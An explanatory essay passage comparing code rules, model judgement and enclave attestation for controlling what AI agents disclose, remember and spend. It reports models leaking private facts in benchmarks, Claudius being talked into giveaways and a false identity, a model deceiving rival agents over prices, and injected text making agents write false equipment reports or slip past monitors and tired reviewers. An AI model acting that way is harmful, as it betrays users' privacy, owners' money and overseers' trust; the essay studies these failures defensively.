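People who would rely on judgement argue that no list of rules can cover every case. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests models by pairing facts about invented people with situations such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. The average person in the test has 147 facts and 46 situations, which makes about 6,700 decisions on what to share. A complete rule book would need an entry for each decision, and every new kind of recipient would add another 147. A language model can decide a case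 that nobody has listed by reading the request and drawing on a general idea of what, for example, loan officers need.

However, many of these decisions have no agreed answer. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label each pair of fact and situation while playing three kinds of people, from someone who distrusts all data collection to someone who hardly minds it. They kept a label only if all the answers agreed. In an average situation, only about 90 of the 147 facts had a label. For the rest, even an excellent judge would have to choose between reasonable views.

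Supporters of fixed code can reply that rules don't have to cover every case if the wrapper withholds whatever they don't mention. That default is safe, but the patient doesn't get her desk because the wrapper withholds information needed to request it.

### Training for disclosure

Developers try to train two habits into a model. The first is to rank instructions by who gave them. Training on an instruction hierarchy teaches the model to ignore an instruction from a less privileged source, such as a web page, when it conflicts with one from the developer or user. If a seller's sample report contained a request for the client's brief, that request would rank near the bottom. This defends against attackers but does little in the case of the employer and the back injury, where nobody has given a bad instruction.

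The second habit is to share what a task needs and nothing more. Reinforcement learning is one way to train it. The model writes a message, and a scorer adds points for each necessary fact and subtracts points for each improper one. Training then makes high-scoring messages more likely. The scorer has to count both kinds of fact, because a model that only lost points for leaks would learn to write empty messages. Another way is self-distillation, in which the model learns from targets it produces itself.

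Both methods change the model's weights, which changes how likely it is to write a particular sentence. They add no barrier between the model and the outside world, so only measurement can show how well they work.

### Leaks without an attacker

In CIMemories, the model receives all of a person's facts as memories, along with a task such as negotiating a lease, and writes the message it would send. A second model checks which facts the message states in full. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran each task five times and reported two figures. The violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in a situation where it should have withheld them. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that it included. The table gives both as percentages.

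| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 57 |
| o3 | 39 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69 | 58 |

GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out the most information that recipients needed. GPT-5's measured leak rate may be slightly too low because GPT-5 also wrote the labels. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the test used invented people and single messages without tools. The ranking therefore matters less than how leaks accumulate.

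After one task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts. After 40 tasks it had leaked 9.6%, or about 14 of the 147, and with five runs of each prompt the figure reached 25.1%. Part of this rise comes from the measure, which counts a fact as leaked from its first disclosure on and so can never fall. But secrets work that way too. If a model has a chance $p$ of revealing a fact each time it writes a message, the chance that the fact is out after $n$ messages is

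$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each message has a 1% chance of leaking a fact, the chance of at least one leak is 33% after 40 messages and 87% after 200. The model also leaked different facts when it received the same prompt again, so a run without leaks is weak evidence that the next run will have none.

In most of the errors, the model identified the relevant area of a person's life but didn't separate the facts the recipient needed from the others in that area. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts, and over five runs it also revealed 14% of the unnecessary ones. Other messages gave a benefits coordinator a divorce case number and told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence.

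Stricter privacy instructions lowered GPT-5's violations, but completeness also fell because its messages contained less information. Larger Qwen3 models did better up to a point, after which the gains levelled off. Letting a model reason before it answered was more promising, since it reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

Training can help much more, at least on a small model. *It Takes Two* (2026) used the same benchmark to test the open model Qwen3-4B. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had a violation rate of about 26%. A version trained with reinforcement learning on disclosure norms had a rate of 21%, and one trained with self-distillation stayed below 5%. These three rates can be compared with each other, but not directly with the table's 69% leak rate for a model from the same family and eight times the size, because the two studies probably set up the test differently.

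Tests closer to office work also find frequent leaks. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues simulated company agents that had to pass on essential content and hold back sensitive details from the same documents, and measured violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that agents with memory broke disclosure norms more often than agents without it, and that the rate grew as their history got longer. In office assistants, the main cause was material from one setting turning up in another.

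*Remembering More, Risking More* found that violations depended most on how widely the wrapper searched the memory store and how heavily it summarised. A simple monitor that checked only what the wrapper had retrieved could predict most violations before the model wrote anything.

### Secrets that no single note contains

Some private facts appear only when an agent combines its notes. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told*, give the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a certain clinic. Together, these individually harmless notes reveal that the user is going to counselling, where and when. If the user later asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counselling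 although the list doesn't require it.

Rules are hard to apply here because when the wrapper saves the first note, the notes that will make it sensitive don't exist yet. Whoever writes the packing list can see what the notes reveal together, so this case is well suited to judgement.

Yang and colleagues built 288 such cases and ran them through six memory systems. The answering model was told not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need, but it still stated the complete secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. A case counted only if at least two of three answers gave away the person, the service, the place and the date. The rate was 22.9% when the model received the full history instead of a few retrieved notes, and zero when it received no history.

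The model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that fully completed at most about a fifth of the tasks. A stronger model might disclose less, or it might be better at combining the clues.

### An AI shopkeeper

Running a shop tests a model's judgement because poor decisions can lose money. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. Its limits were written as instructions in its context. The instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend* told the model that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and asked it not to order far more than the shop could hold.

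Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that customers talked it into offering discount codes and that it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

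For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, whose approval was required for financial decisions. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the shop just as much. Anthropic thinks this happened because both agents ran on the same underlying model and so had the same blind spots. The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic suspects it did so in spite of the manager.

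Procedures helped more. Anthropic had Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, and gave it an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius also could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

One episode shows why judgement is needed and how it can fail. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Hardly anyone would think to write a rule about onion futures into a payment function. Both models also missed the problem, and the shop avoided it only because an employee happened to know the law.

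Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal run the shop in their newsroom. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, as PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts. A reporter's own account, published in Hebrew as Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, adds detail. At first a person had to approve each order. Later the agent could make single purchases of up to $80 from a starting budget of $1,000. It followed its rules while only a few colleagues were in the channel, but gave in after nearly 70 journalists joined. Over more than 140 messages, one of them persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a giveaway. Another cited an invented company policy. The shop lost more than $1,000.

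The $80 limit applied to the agent's purchases, but most of the damage came from the prices it charged. A rule in code against selling below cost would have prevented the giveaway, however long the conversation went on. But it would also have prevented a clearance sale of stale crisps, which a shopkeeper with good judgement would run.

Newer models seem to fail in other ways. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in a simulated market in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals, including Claude Opus 5, to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. A budget check would have allowed every step. Better bargaining also doesn't guarantee a working business. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that a real shop run by Andon Labs' software had no customers and was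 losing money fast.

### Judgement under attack

The reporters attacked Claudius by talking to it. Text hidden in documents is a harder test, and Aljumaily and colleagues compared judgement and code on the same attacks. They wrote 13 tasks for an agent with 12 tools. Five tools read sources such as email and files, and the other seven take actions such as sending messages or changing the settings of industrial equipment. The agents were two small open models, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Separate code checked what each agent actually did.

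Two defences besides the warning rely on a model's judgement. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can tell it from the user's words, and a detector is a second call to a model that looks for injections. The other defences are monitors in code, and the strictest bases the agent's permissions on the user's task. The table gives the percentage of attacks that achieved their goal and the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

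| Defence | Attacks, 1.5B | Tasks, 1.5B | Attacks, 7B | Tasks, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 50 | 86 | 99 |
| Warning | 65 | 59 | 55 | 100 |
| Warning and spotlighting | 42 | 54 | 40 | 100 |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10 | 37 | 0 | 100 |
| List of permitted tools | 42 | 78 | 67 | 99 |
| Careful argument checks | 9 | 68 | 22 | 95 |
| Task-bound monitor | 1.3 | 71 | 7.7 | 99 |
| Monitor, spotlighting and detector | 0 | 44 | 0 | 100 |

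Few attacks succeeded under the task-bound monitor, but almost none of this was due to the models' good judgement, since they still requested the attacker's action in most episodes. The attacks that got past the monitor all belonged to one task, in which the agent had to write a status report on the pressure in a piece of equipment. The attacker's text told the agent to describe the pressure as normal when it wasn't. The agent had permission to write the report, and the monitor could not tell a true report from a false one. Each task accounts for 12 of the 156 episodes, and 12 attacks succeeded with the larger model, so it wrote the false report every time. The detector stopped all of these attacks by recognising the instruction before the agent could act on it.

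On the smaller 1.5B model, the detector did less well and also interfered with ordinary work, while the monitor helped the agent finish more of it. Without a monitor or an attacker, the model mistakenly took at least one unauthorised action in 40% of ordinary episodes. The monitor blocked those actions, and the share of tasks the agent finished rose from 50% to 71%.

The detector was the same model as the agent, with a different prompt. Seymour Cash also ran on the same model as the agent it supervised, and was a poor check on it. The detector's task may have been easier, since it only had to determine whether a text contained an instruction, while Cash had to weigh a customer's plea against the shop's profits.

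The experiment favours the monitor because its permissions were the same list that the researchers used to decide whether an action was authorised, so it could hardly fail on the actions that list covered. A real owner would have to write the list without knowing how each action would be judged. The experiment also favours the detector, because the attack texts were fixed and real attackers can adapt. Aljumaily and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted to their target defeated 12 recent defences, most of them in more than 90% of attempts, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

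Even an attacker without such skill can often get past a warning by trying repeatedly. From the measured rates, Aljumaily and colleagues calculated how often an attacker using the most effective wording would succeed at least once in ten attempts. With the warning alone, the attacker would succeed in 91% of cases against the smaller model and 85% against the larger. With the monitor, the figure is 8% for both models, because repeated attempts succeed only on the status report task.

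### Asking a person

An owner can also have a person approve risky actions. An analyst at the consultancy would notice that a search query names the client, and she might know about onion futures. But she also gets tired, and a hijacked agent can keep asking, so she may eventually approve something she should have refused.

Aljumaily and colleagues did not test any real reviewers. They simulated them with a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a bad request:

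$$h = 0.9 \times \max(0.3,\ 1-0.3L) \times 0.93^k$$

Here $L$ is the average number of approval requests in an ordinary task, used as a proxy for reviewer fatigue, and $k$ is the number of earlier attempts and requests by the attacker. If an ordinary task produces 0.6 requests, the reviewer has a 74% chance of catching the first bad one. That chance falls to 36% after ten earlier attempts and requests by the attacker. The constants are assumptions, so the results illustrate how approval can fail but do not estimate how often it does.

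In the simulation, when a model always obeyed the attacker and repeated its requests, a reviewer without a monitor let through a severe action, such as changing the settings of equipment, in every episode. Even when the researchers removed fatigue and the effect of repetition, this happened in 93% of episodes, because a reviewer who catches nine in ten bad requests will miss at least one out of 25 about 93% of the time.

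Capping approval requests helps, and the wrapper can enforce the cap with a counter. After a fixed number of requests in one episode, the wrapper refuses the rest without asking the reviewer. The share of episodes with a severe action was 100% without a cap, 17% with a cap of one, 37% with a cap of two and 98% with a cap of eight. With the cap of one, the wrapper also refused some legitimate requests, and the agent finished 95.4% of ordinary tasks instead of 99.5%.

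The simulated reviewer added nothing when it checked the most dangerous actions, because the task-bound monitor had already refused every improper request of that kind. Reviewing milder actions, such as writing a report, was worthwhile once the agent had read untrusted text. It cut the attack success rate with the fully obedient model from 23% to 9% and required about one approval request for every two ordinary tasks.

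For the consultancy, this suggests that the ledger should enforce the budget and the analyst should review only what code can't decide, such as a search query that draws on the brief. The wrapper should show her the exact text it is about to send, since a hijacked model's description of the query could make it seem harmless. If a task needs more than a few approvals, the wrapper can stop it and show her the whole record.

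Real reviewers may do better or worse than the formula. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may approve everything to clear the queue, and cite interviews in which security analysts described the burden of checking alarms and the burnout it causes.

### A new measurement for every model

An owner who relies on a model's judgement has to find out how good it is, and this varies between models. In the Aljumaily comparison, the warning clearly helped only the larger model. Spotlighting had cut the success rate of attacks on GPT models from over 50% to under 2% in its original tests, but 40% or more of attacks on the two Qwen models still succeeded, even when it was combined with the warning. In a separate run on the 1.5B model, an injected request worked half the time when it was presented as coming from the document's owner, but only 4% of the time when it was presented as an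 urgent system notice.

Models vary as much in what they disclose. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users from private and shared memories, found that the Kimi models leaked the most and OpenAI's models the least. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training, even on harmless material, can damage a model's ability to judge what to withhold. For instance, a model trained to be more helpful may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An owner therefore can't rely on earlier test results after fine-tuning a model or after its provider updates it.

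The main argument for fixed code, according to its supporters, is that its failures can be predicted. Every attack that the task-bound monitor let through was a false status report, and a careful reader of the policy could have predicted that before any test, whichever model ran. The failures of designs such as CaMeL and FIDES can be predicted in the same way, as long as the labels are right.

Those who favour judgement can answer that a false pressure reading in a factory may be the most dangerous attack in the set, and that stricter checks on the arguments would not have stopped it, the onion contract or the counselling appointment. A detector or a person has at least a chance of catching such cases, including ones that nobody thought of when writing the policy.

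Measuring how often a detector fails takes a lot of testing. The detector on the larger model stopped all 156 attacks, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the consultancy would need to test about 3,000 attacks without a failure. It would have to repeat the test after each change of model, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack it had tried.

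## Proving the rules to an outsider with secure hardware

The ledger and the labels protect the consultancy from its own agent, but they give the seller of the reports very little protection. The consultancy could publish a wrapper that erases unbought reports and then run a different one, and the seller would see the same messages either way.

People who want secure hardware to provide proof accept that fixed code can enforce a rule about what an agent may remember, spend or disclose, but argue that the rule is worth little to a counterparty who can't check it.

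### Enclaves and attestation

Whoever runs a computer can normally read everything in its memory. A cloud company can do this through its hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among many customers. An enclave blocks this access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the chip maker AMD's version, which protects a whole virtual machine (one customer's share of the hardware, with its own operating system). The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and checks for attempts to swap or alter the encrypted data. A small security processor on the same chip creates the key.

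Encryption alone doesn't help the seller, because the consultancy still chooses which program goes into the enclave. The seller also needs attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of which program the enclave is running. If the consultancy rents such a machine for its wrapper, the process could go like this:

1. The consultancy publishes the wrapper's code. The seller builds the program from it and computes its measurement, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
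2. The cloud company starts the virtual machine. As each page of memory loads, the security processor combines the page's fingerprint and location with the previous result, so the final measurement depends on everything loaded and on the order.
3. The seller sends a random number. The wrapper creates an encryption key and asks the security processor for a statement containing the measurement and a fingerprint of the key and the random number.
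4. The security processor signs the statement with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture.
5. The seller checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with its own. The random number shows that the statement isn't an old one. The seller then encrypts the three reports so that only the holder of the wrapper's key can read them.

The measurement covers only what the machine loads at the start, not files the wrapper reads from disk later or code it downloads. If the erasure rule is in a settings file, the consultancy has to load that file at the start or include its fingerprint in the signed statement.

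This gap can also be useful. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that measures the wrapper before loading the developer's agent, so outsiders can verify the wrapper without seeing the developer's prompts. The consultancy could likewise prove that it erases unbought reports without revealing how its agent chooses which to buy.

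### Forgetting that the other side can see

In game theory, an information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart when it has to act. Before the research agent reads a report, "this report is valuable" and "this report is worthless" belong to the same set. Reading the report splits the set in two. Most game theory assumes that players never forget, so the split is permanent.

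Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, add an imaginary pill called X that merges the sets again. In simplified form, X works as follows:

- The player remembers whether it took X.
- X can merge situations that the player could once tell apart, but it can't create new distinctions.
- Nothing that happens later brings back what the player forgot.
- The other players see the player take X.

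Erasing text from an AI agent's context has the same effect as the pill, and attestation lets the other players verify the erasure. Schlegel and Sun apply the idea to the inspection paradox by having the buyer pay in advance. An intermediary holds the money while the buyer inspects the information, and a dissatisfied buyer gets a refund only after visibly forgetting what it read.

Visible forgetting can also benefit the player who forgets. In another of their examples, a shop meets the same customer on two days. The most he would pay lies between 0 and 1, is the same on both days, and is equally likely to be any value in that range. If the shop remembers him, buying on the first day reveals that he can afford a higher price on the second, so he holds back. In equilibrium, the shop charges 0.30 on the first day, and only a customer who would pay at least 0.60 buys. On the second day the shop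 charges 0.60 if he bought and 0.30 if he didn't. Its average revenue is

$$0.4 \times (0.30 + 0.60) + 0.3 \times 0.30 = 0.45$$

The first term covers customers who buy on both days, and the second covers those who buy only on the second day. (The paper swaps the weights 0.4 and 0.3 in its sum but gives the correct total.) If the customer can see that the shop forgets him overnight, he has no reason to put off buying. The shop then charges 0.50 on each day, and its average revenue rises to 0.50.

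This improvement leaves customers worse off. Their average gain, the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay, falls from 0.325 to 0.25, and the total for both sides falls from 0.775 to 0.75. A player that can credibly forget has a new way to commit itself, but this doesn't always make everyone better off.

### NDAI agreements

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out what an inventor and an investor would gain from such a commitment. The name combines AI with NDA (non-disclosure agreement).

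In their model, an invention has a value $\omega$ between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. The seller could realise a fraction $a$ of that value alone, for example by developing the invention without the investor. Suppose the seller reveals a part worth $d$ with no protection:

| Buyer's choice | Seller receives | Buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a price $P$ | $P + a(\omega - d)$ | $d - P$ |
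| Use the idea without paying | $a(\omega - d)$ | $d$ |

The buyer is always better off by $P$ if it doesn't pay. The seller expects this and reveals nothing, so the seller receives $a\omega$ and the buyer receives nothing.

An NDAI agreement moves the negotiation into an enclave:

1. The seller learns the invention's value.
2. Both parties decide whether to send agents into the enclave. If either refuses, the outcome is the same as without protection.
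3. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget. The seller gives its agent the invention, or as much of it as the enclave can safely protect.
4. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they negotiate a price.
5. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller together. If either declines or time runs out, the enclave deletes the session.

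Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split equally whatever the deal adds to their fallback positions. The seller's fallback is $a\omega$ and the buyer's is zero, so the deal adds $(1-a)\omega$, and the price is

$$P = a\omega + \frac{(1-a)\omega}{2} = \theta\omega, \qquad \theta = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

With $a = 0.4$ and a value of 0.5, the seller's share $\theta$ is 0.7 and the price is 0.35. The seller receives 0.35 instead of 0.20, and the buyer gains 0.15 instead of 0. Both are better off, so both want to use the enclave, and the seller reveals everything.

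This result assumes that the buyer's agent can judge an invention's value by reading about it. The order biases in the simulated markets give some reason to doubt this. The model also fits an invention with one buyer better than a market report, because a publisher that fails to sell the consultancy a copy can still sell the report to others.

### When the buyer's agent overpays

Stephenson and colleagues next let the buyer's agent make mistakes. It should offer $\theta\omega$ but misses by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from $-E$ to $E$. The seller's agent rejects any offer below $\theta\omega$, so the buyer loses money only when its agent pays too much, and a budget cap limits that loss.

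For $\theta = 0.6$, the buyer's average payoff stays positive up to an error size $E$ of 0.6 with the cap, and only up to 0.4 without it. The buyer would gain 0.2 on an average deal if there were no errors. Without a cap, the average overpayment is half of $E$, so it uses up this gain when $E$ reaches 0.4. A cap of 0.6 cuts off the largest overpayments, and the average reaches 0.2 only when $E$ is 0.6. The cap helps less as the seller's share grows. For $\theta = 0.7$, as in the example above, the same calculation gives limits of about 0.36 with the cap and 0.30 without it.

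Stephenson and colleagues' calculation doesn't really support their conclusion that the cap and the seller's right to refuse preserve most of the benefits of trade. Half the errors are negative, and the seller's agent rejects even a tiny underpayment, so half the deals fail however small the errors are. A seller's agent that accepted any price above its fallback would save many of them.

The buyer must also choose the cap in step 3, before its agent has seen the invention. The main text sets the cap at the invention's value, or at the most the enclave can protect if that is lower, but the buyer doesn't yet know the invention's value. The appendix, which produces the figures above, sets the cap at $\theta$, the correct price for the most valuable invention possible. A buyer can calculate $\theta$ in advance only if it knows the highest possible value and the seller's fallback.

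Even then, a cap of 0.7 would let the agent pay 0.7 for an invention worth 0.5. A cap of 0.35 would prevent that loss but would also rule out paying the full price for anything worth more than 0.5. Letting the agent set its own cap after reading wouldn't help, because the cap is there to limit that agent's mistakes. The buyer would probably base the cap on what it can afford to lose, as the consultancy does with its 100 credits, and have the ledger enforce it inside the enclave.

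A buyer could also set a low cap to push the price down. Stephenson and colleagues reply that sellers with a good fallback would then leave, while others could reveal less or demand to see the budget first.

### How valuable a secret can be

An enclave's provider might break into it if the secret is valuable enough. To make this harder, Stephenson and colleagues split the secret among several providers, so that any $k$ of them can reconstruct it together but fewer learn nothing. Suppose $k$ providers conspire, and the chance that someone catches them is $q$. If nobody does, each gains $\omega/k$, with $\omega$ now in dollars. If someone does, each pays a penalty $C$. The conspiracy doesn't pay if

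$$(1-q)\,\frac{\omega}{k} \le qC, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \omega \le \frac{kq}{1-q}\,C$$

The paper's version of this condition uses two different values for $q$. If $p$ is the chance that a single provider's breach is discovered, the left side uses $p^k$, the chance that all $k$ breaches are discovered. The right side, which gives the limit on the secret's value, follows from $1-(1-p)^k$, the chance that at least one is discovered. The second value makes more sense, because one discovery is enough to expose the conspiracy.

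The choice matters a great deal. The table uses the estimates from the paper's appendix: a 0.5% chance of detecting each breach, three conspirators and a penalty of $7.5 billion each.

| Chance of detection | $q$ | Most valuable secret protected |
|---|---|---|
| $p^k$ | 0.0000125% | about $2,800 |
| $1-(1-p)^k$ | 1.5% | about $340 million |
| $1-(1-p)^{k^2}$ | 4.4% | about $1 billion |

The last row is the appendix's own estimate, which adds the assumption that larger conspiracies are much easier to notice. The penalty is also a guess, based on the assumptions that five providers share a market with $15 billion in yearly revenue and that a provider loses this whole business if caught. Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

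Even $340 million is probably too high for a real provider, because the condition covers only one secret at a time. A provider that hosts thousands of deals could steal from all of them in a single breach.

Splitting the secret also makes it harder for a language model to read. No single enclave is allowed to hold the whole text, so several machines would have to run the model jointly, each on its own piece. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, warns that this is slow and needs a lot of network traffic.

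### Whether agents act on the proof

Under the theory, the seller's agent reveals the whole invention once the enclave makes that safe, but real models may not. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, first tried the idea in the board game Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances. When their negotiations were protected, the models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models didn't recognise when they were protected, and designed a test of this.

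A model played the agent of an inventor, and a buyer's agent asked it for full technical details. The prompt explained the idea of NDAI agreements and then described one of four situations:

- The agent is not in an enclave, and its messages may leak.
- The agent is in an enclave.
- The agent is in an enclave, and a tool it must call reports that the attestation is valid.
- The same, but the tool reports that the attestation has failed.

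Ten models each handled ten inventions five times in each situation, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| Model | No enclave | Enclave claimed | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
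| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| **Mean** | **0.303** | **0.445** | **0.468** | **0.091** |

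The experiment used no real enclave, and the tool returned a prewritten answer. Bottazzi and Park consider this acceptable because a model's only information about its surroundings is the text in its context. They also point out that nobody outside a real enclave could read the replies to score them.

On average, the bare claim of an enclave raised disclosure much more than the passing attestation did, although anyone can write such a claim into a prompt. The attestation's average effect was small because models reacted in opposite ways, with seven disclosing more after it passed and three disclosing less. Disclosure by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by about 71%, and at least half of their replies disclosed nothing. Without these two models, mean disclosure rises from 0.39 with the claim to 0.54 with the passing attestation.

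Every model disclosed less when attestation failed, but GPT-5.2 still disclosed 44% of the details. Low scores in the other situations may not be mistakes, because the prompt also told the agent to weigh progress toward a deal against the risk of leaks, and a careful negotiator might withhold details from a buyer who hasn't yet made an offer.

Software can verify the signature better than a model can. The wrapper can give the agent the invention only if the signature is valid, so the agent has nothing to disclose if the check fails. If the check succeeds, the model still has to decide how much to reveal.

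### Attested code can still be wrong

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program does what its publisher claims. As Asad and colleagues put it, the measurement "is identity, not behavior." If a bug in the consultancy's wrapper copies unbought reports into a log, the attestation will still correctly identify the wrapper but won't reveal the bug. The seller has to study the code or rely on someone who has, which is another reason to keep the wrapper small.

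Jin and colleagues ran into this problem with guardrails, programs that check an agent's output. Their system proves that a specific guardrail ran before the agent's reply went out. In tests, the verification caught every change they made to the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the reply. But the content filter they used flagged only 54% of unsafe material, and a dishonest developer can study its public code to find replies that get past it. They warn against advertising the result as proof of safety. The developer's unmeasured agent might also bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave, so they suggest that anything the wrapper loads later be limited to prompts.

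*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting an agent's behaviour as well as which program started, by checking the agent's observed actions against limits derived from its authorised job. An outsider would then also learn whether those actions stayed within the limits, but would still have to trust the limits.

### Attacks on the hardware

The consultancy has a motive to break the enclave and, if it hosts the machine, the physical access to do so. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment can extract the secret keys that sign attestations, even from fully updated machines. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the stolen keys also let attackers get around Nvidia's protection for AI workloads. With such a key, the consultancy could run any wrapper and present a valid signature for the one it claims to run.

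Intel and AMD don't plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. In September 2026, another team forged attestations on Intel machines with a device costing less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The effect on AMD's chips was more limited.

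Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root attestation secret of AMD's first-generation chips with software alone. In *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, Khandelwal reports two attacks from November 2026 that let a malicious host read protected data on AMD servers. One can also fake the signed statement.

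The link between the attestation and the connection can fail too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led from TU Dresden in which a client verified a genuine enclave but sent its data to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the signed statement to the connection, and none prevented this. Step 5 of the process above depends on such a link, so the seller can't assume from a correct key fingerprint that it is connected to the enclave it verified.

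The physical attacks make the machine's location important. A seller could reasonably insist on a large cloud company's data centre, where the consultancy's staff can't touch the hardware. But the signed statement may not show the location. According to *Physical integrity*, Google's attestations for Intel and AMD machines contain no signature showing that the machine is in a Google data centre. Microsoft provides such a signature, but outsiders can't match the software that manages the virtual machine to its published source code. Amazon's statements are the easiest to verify, but its Nitro system doesn't encrypt memory and gives no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access. With any of the three, the seller has to trust the cloud company.

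An attack may not be worth the trouble for three reports that cost 125 credits. But the equipment is reusable, so a buyer that inspects thousands of reports a year could recover its cost. The formula for the most valuable secret the enclave can protect also assumes some chance of detection. If the consultancy attacks a machine in its own office, that chance may be close to zero, in which case the enclave can protect only secrets worth almost nothing.

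### The model provider's copy

Most agents call a language model on another company's servers, and erasing the reports from the enclave doesn't affect that company's copy. Jin and colleagues' system has this limitation. The attested code shows which provider the wrapper calls and can confirm that it reached the genuine service, but users still have to decide whether to trust that provider.

The consultancy could instead run an open model inside the enclave, or use a provider that runs its own models in enclaves. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which Nvidia's protection reduced performance by no more than 7%, so speed needn't be the main obstacle. The seller would then also have to trust Nvidia, whose protection was affected by the 2025 attack too.

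Enclave attestation identifies the agent's code but not the model that produced an answer. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a method called SVIP that verifies the model. Neither method shows whether an outside provider kept a copy of the text.

### Where enclaves are in use

Enclaves are already in commercial use. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast rely on them, and the Dresden research affected both. Blockchain projects such as Secret Network also depend on attestation. In a 2025 demonstration, researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and obtain a secret key meant only for trusted machines.

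Jin and colleagues have deployed their guardrail proof in a chatbot on Telegram, where users can request the signed statement during a conversation. Responses took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave.

Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX, the technology that Stephenson and colleagues used as their example, in favour of one that protects whole virtual machines. AI agents seem to be an important reason for Intel's plans, because they handle sensitive data across many systems.

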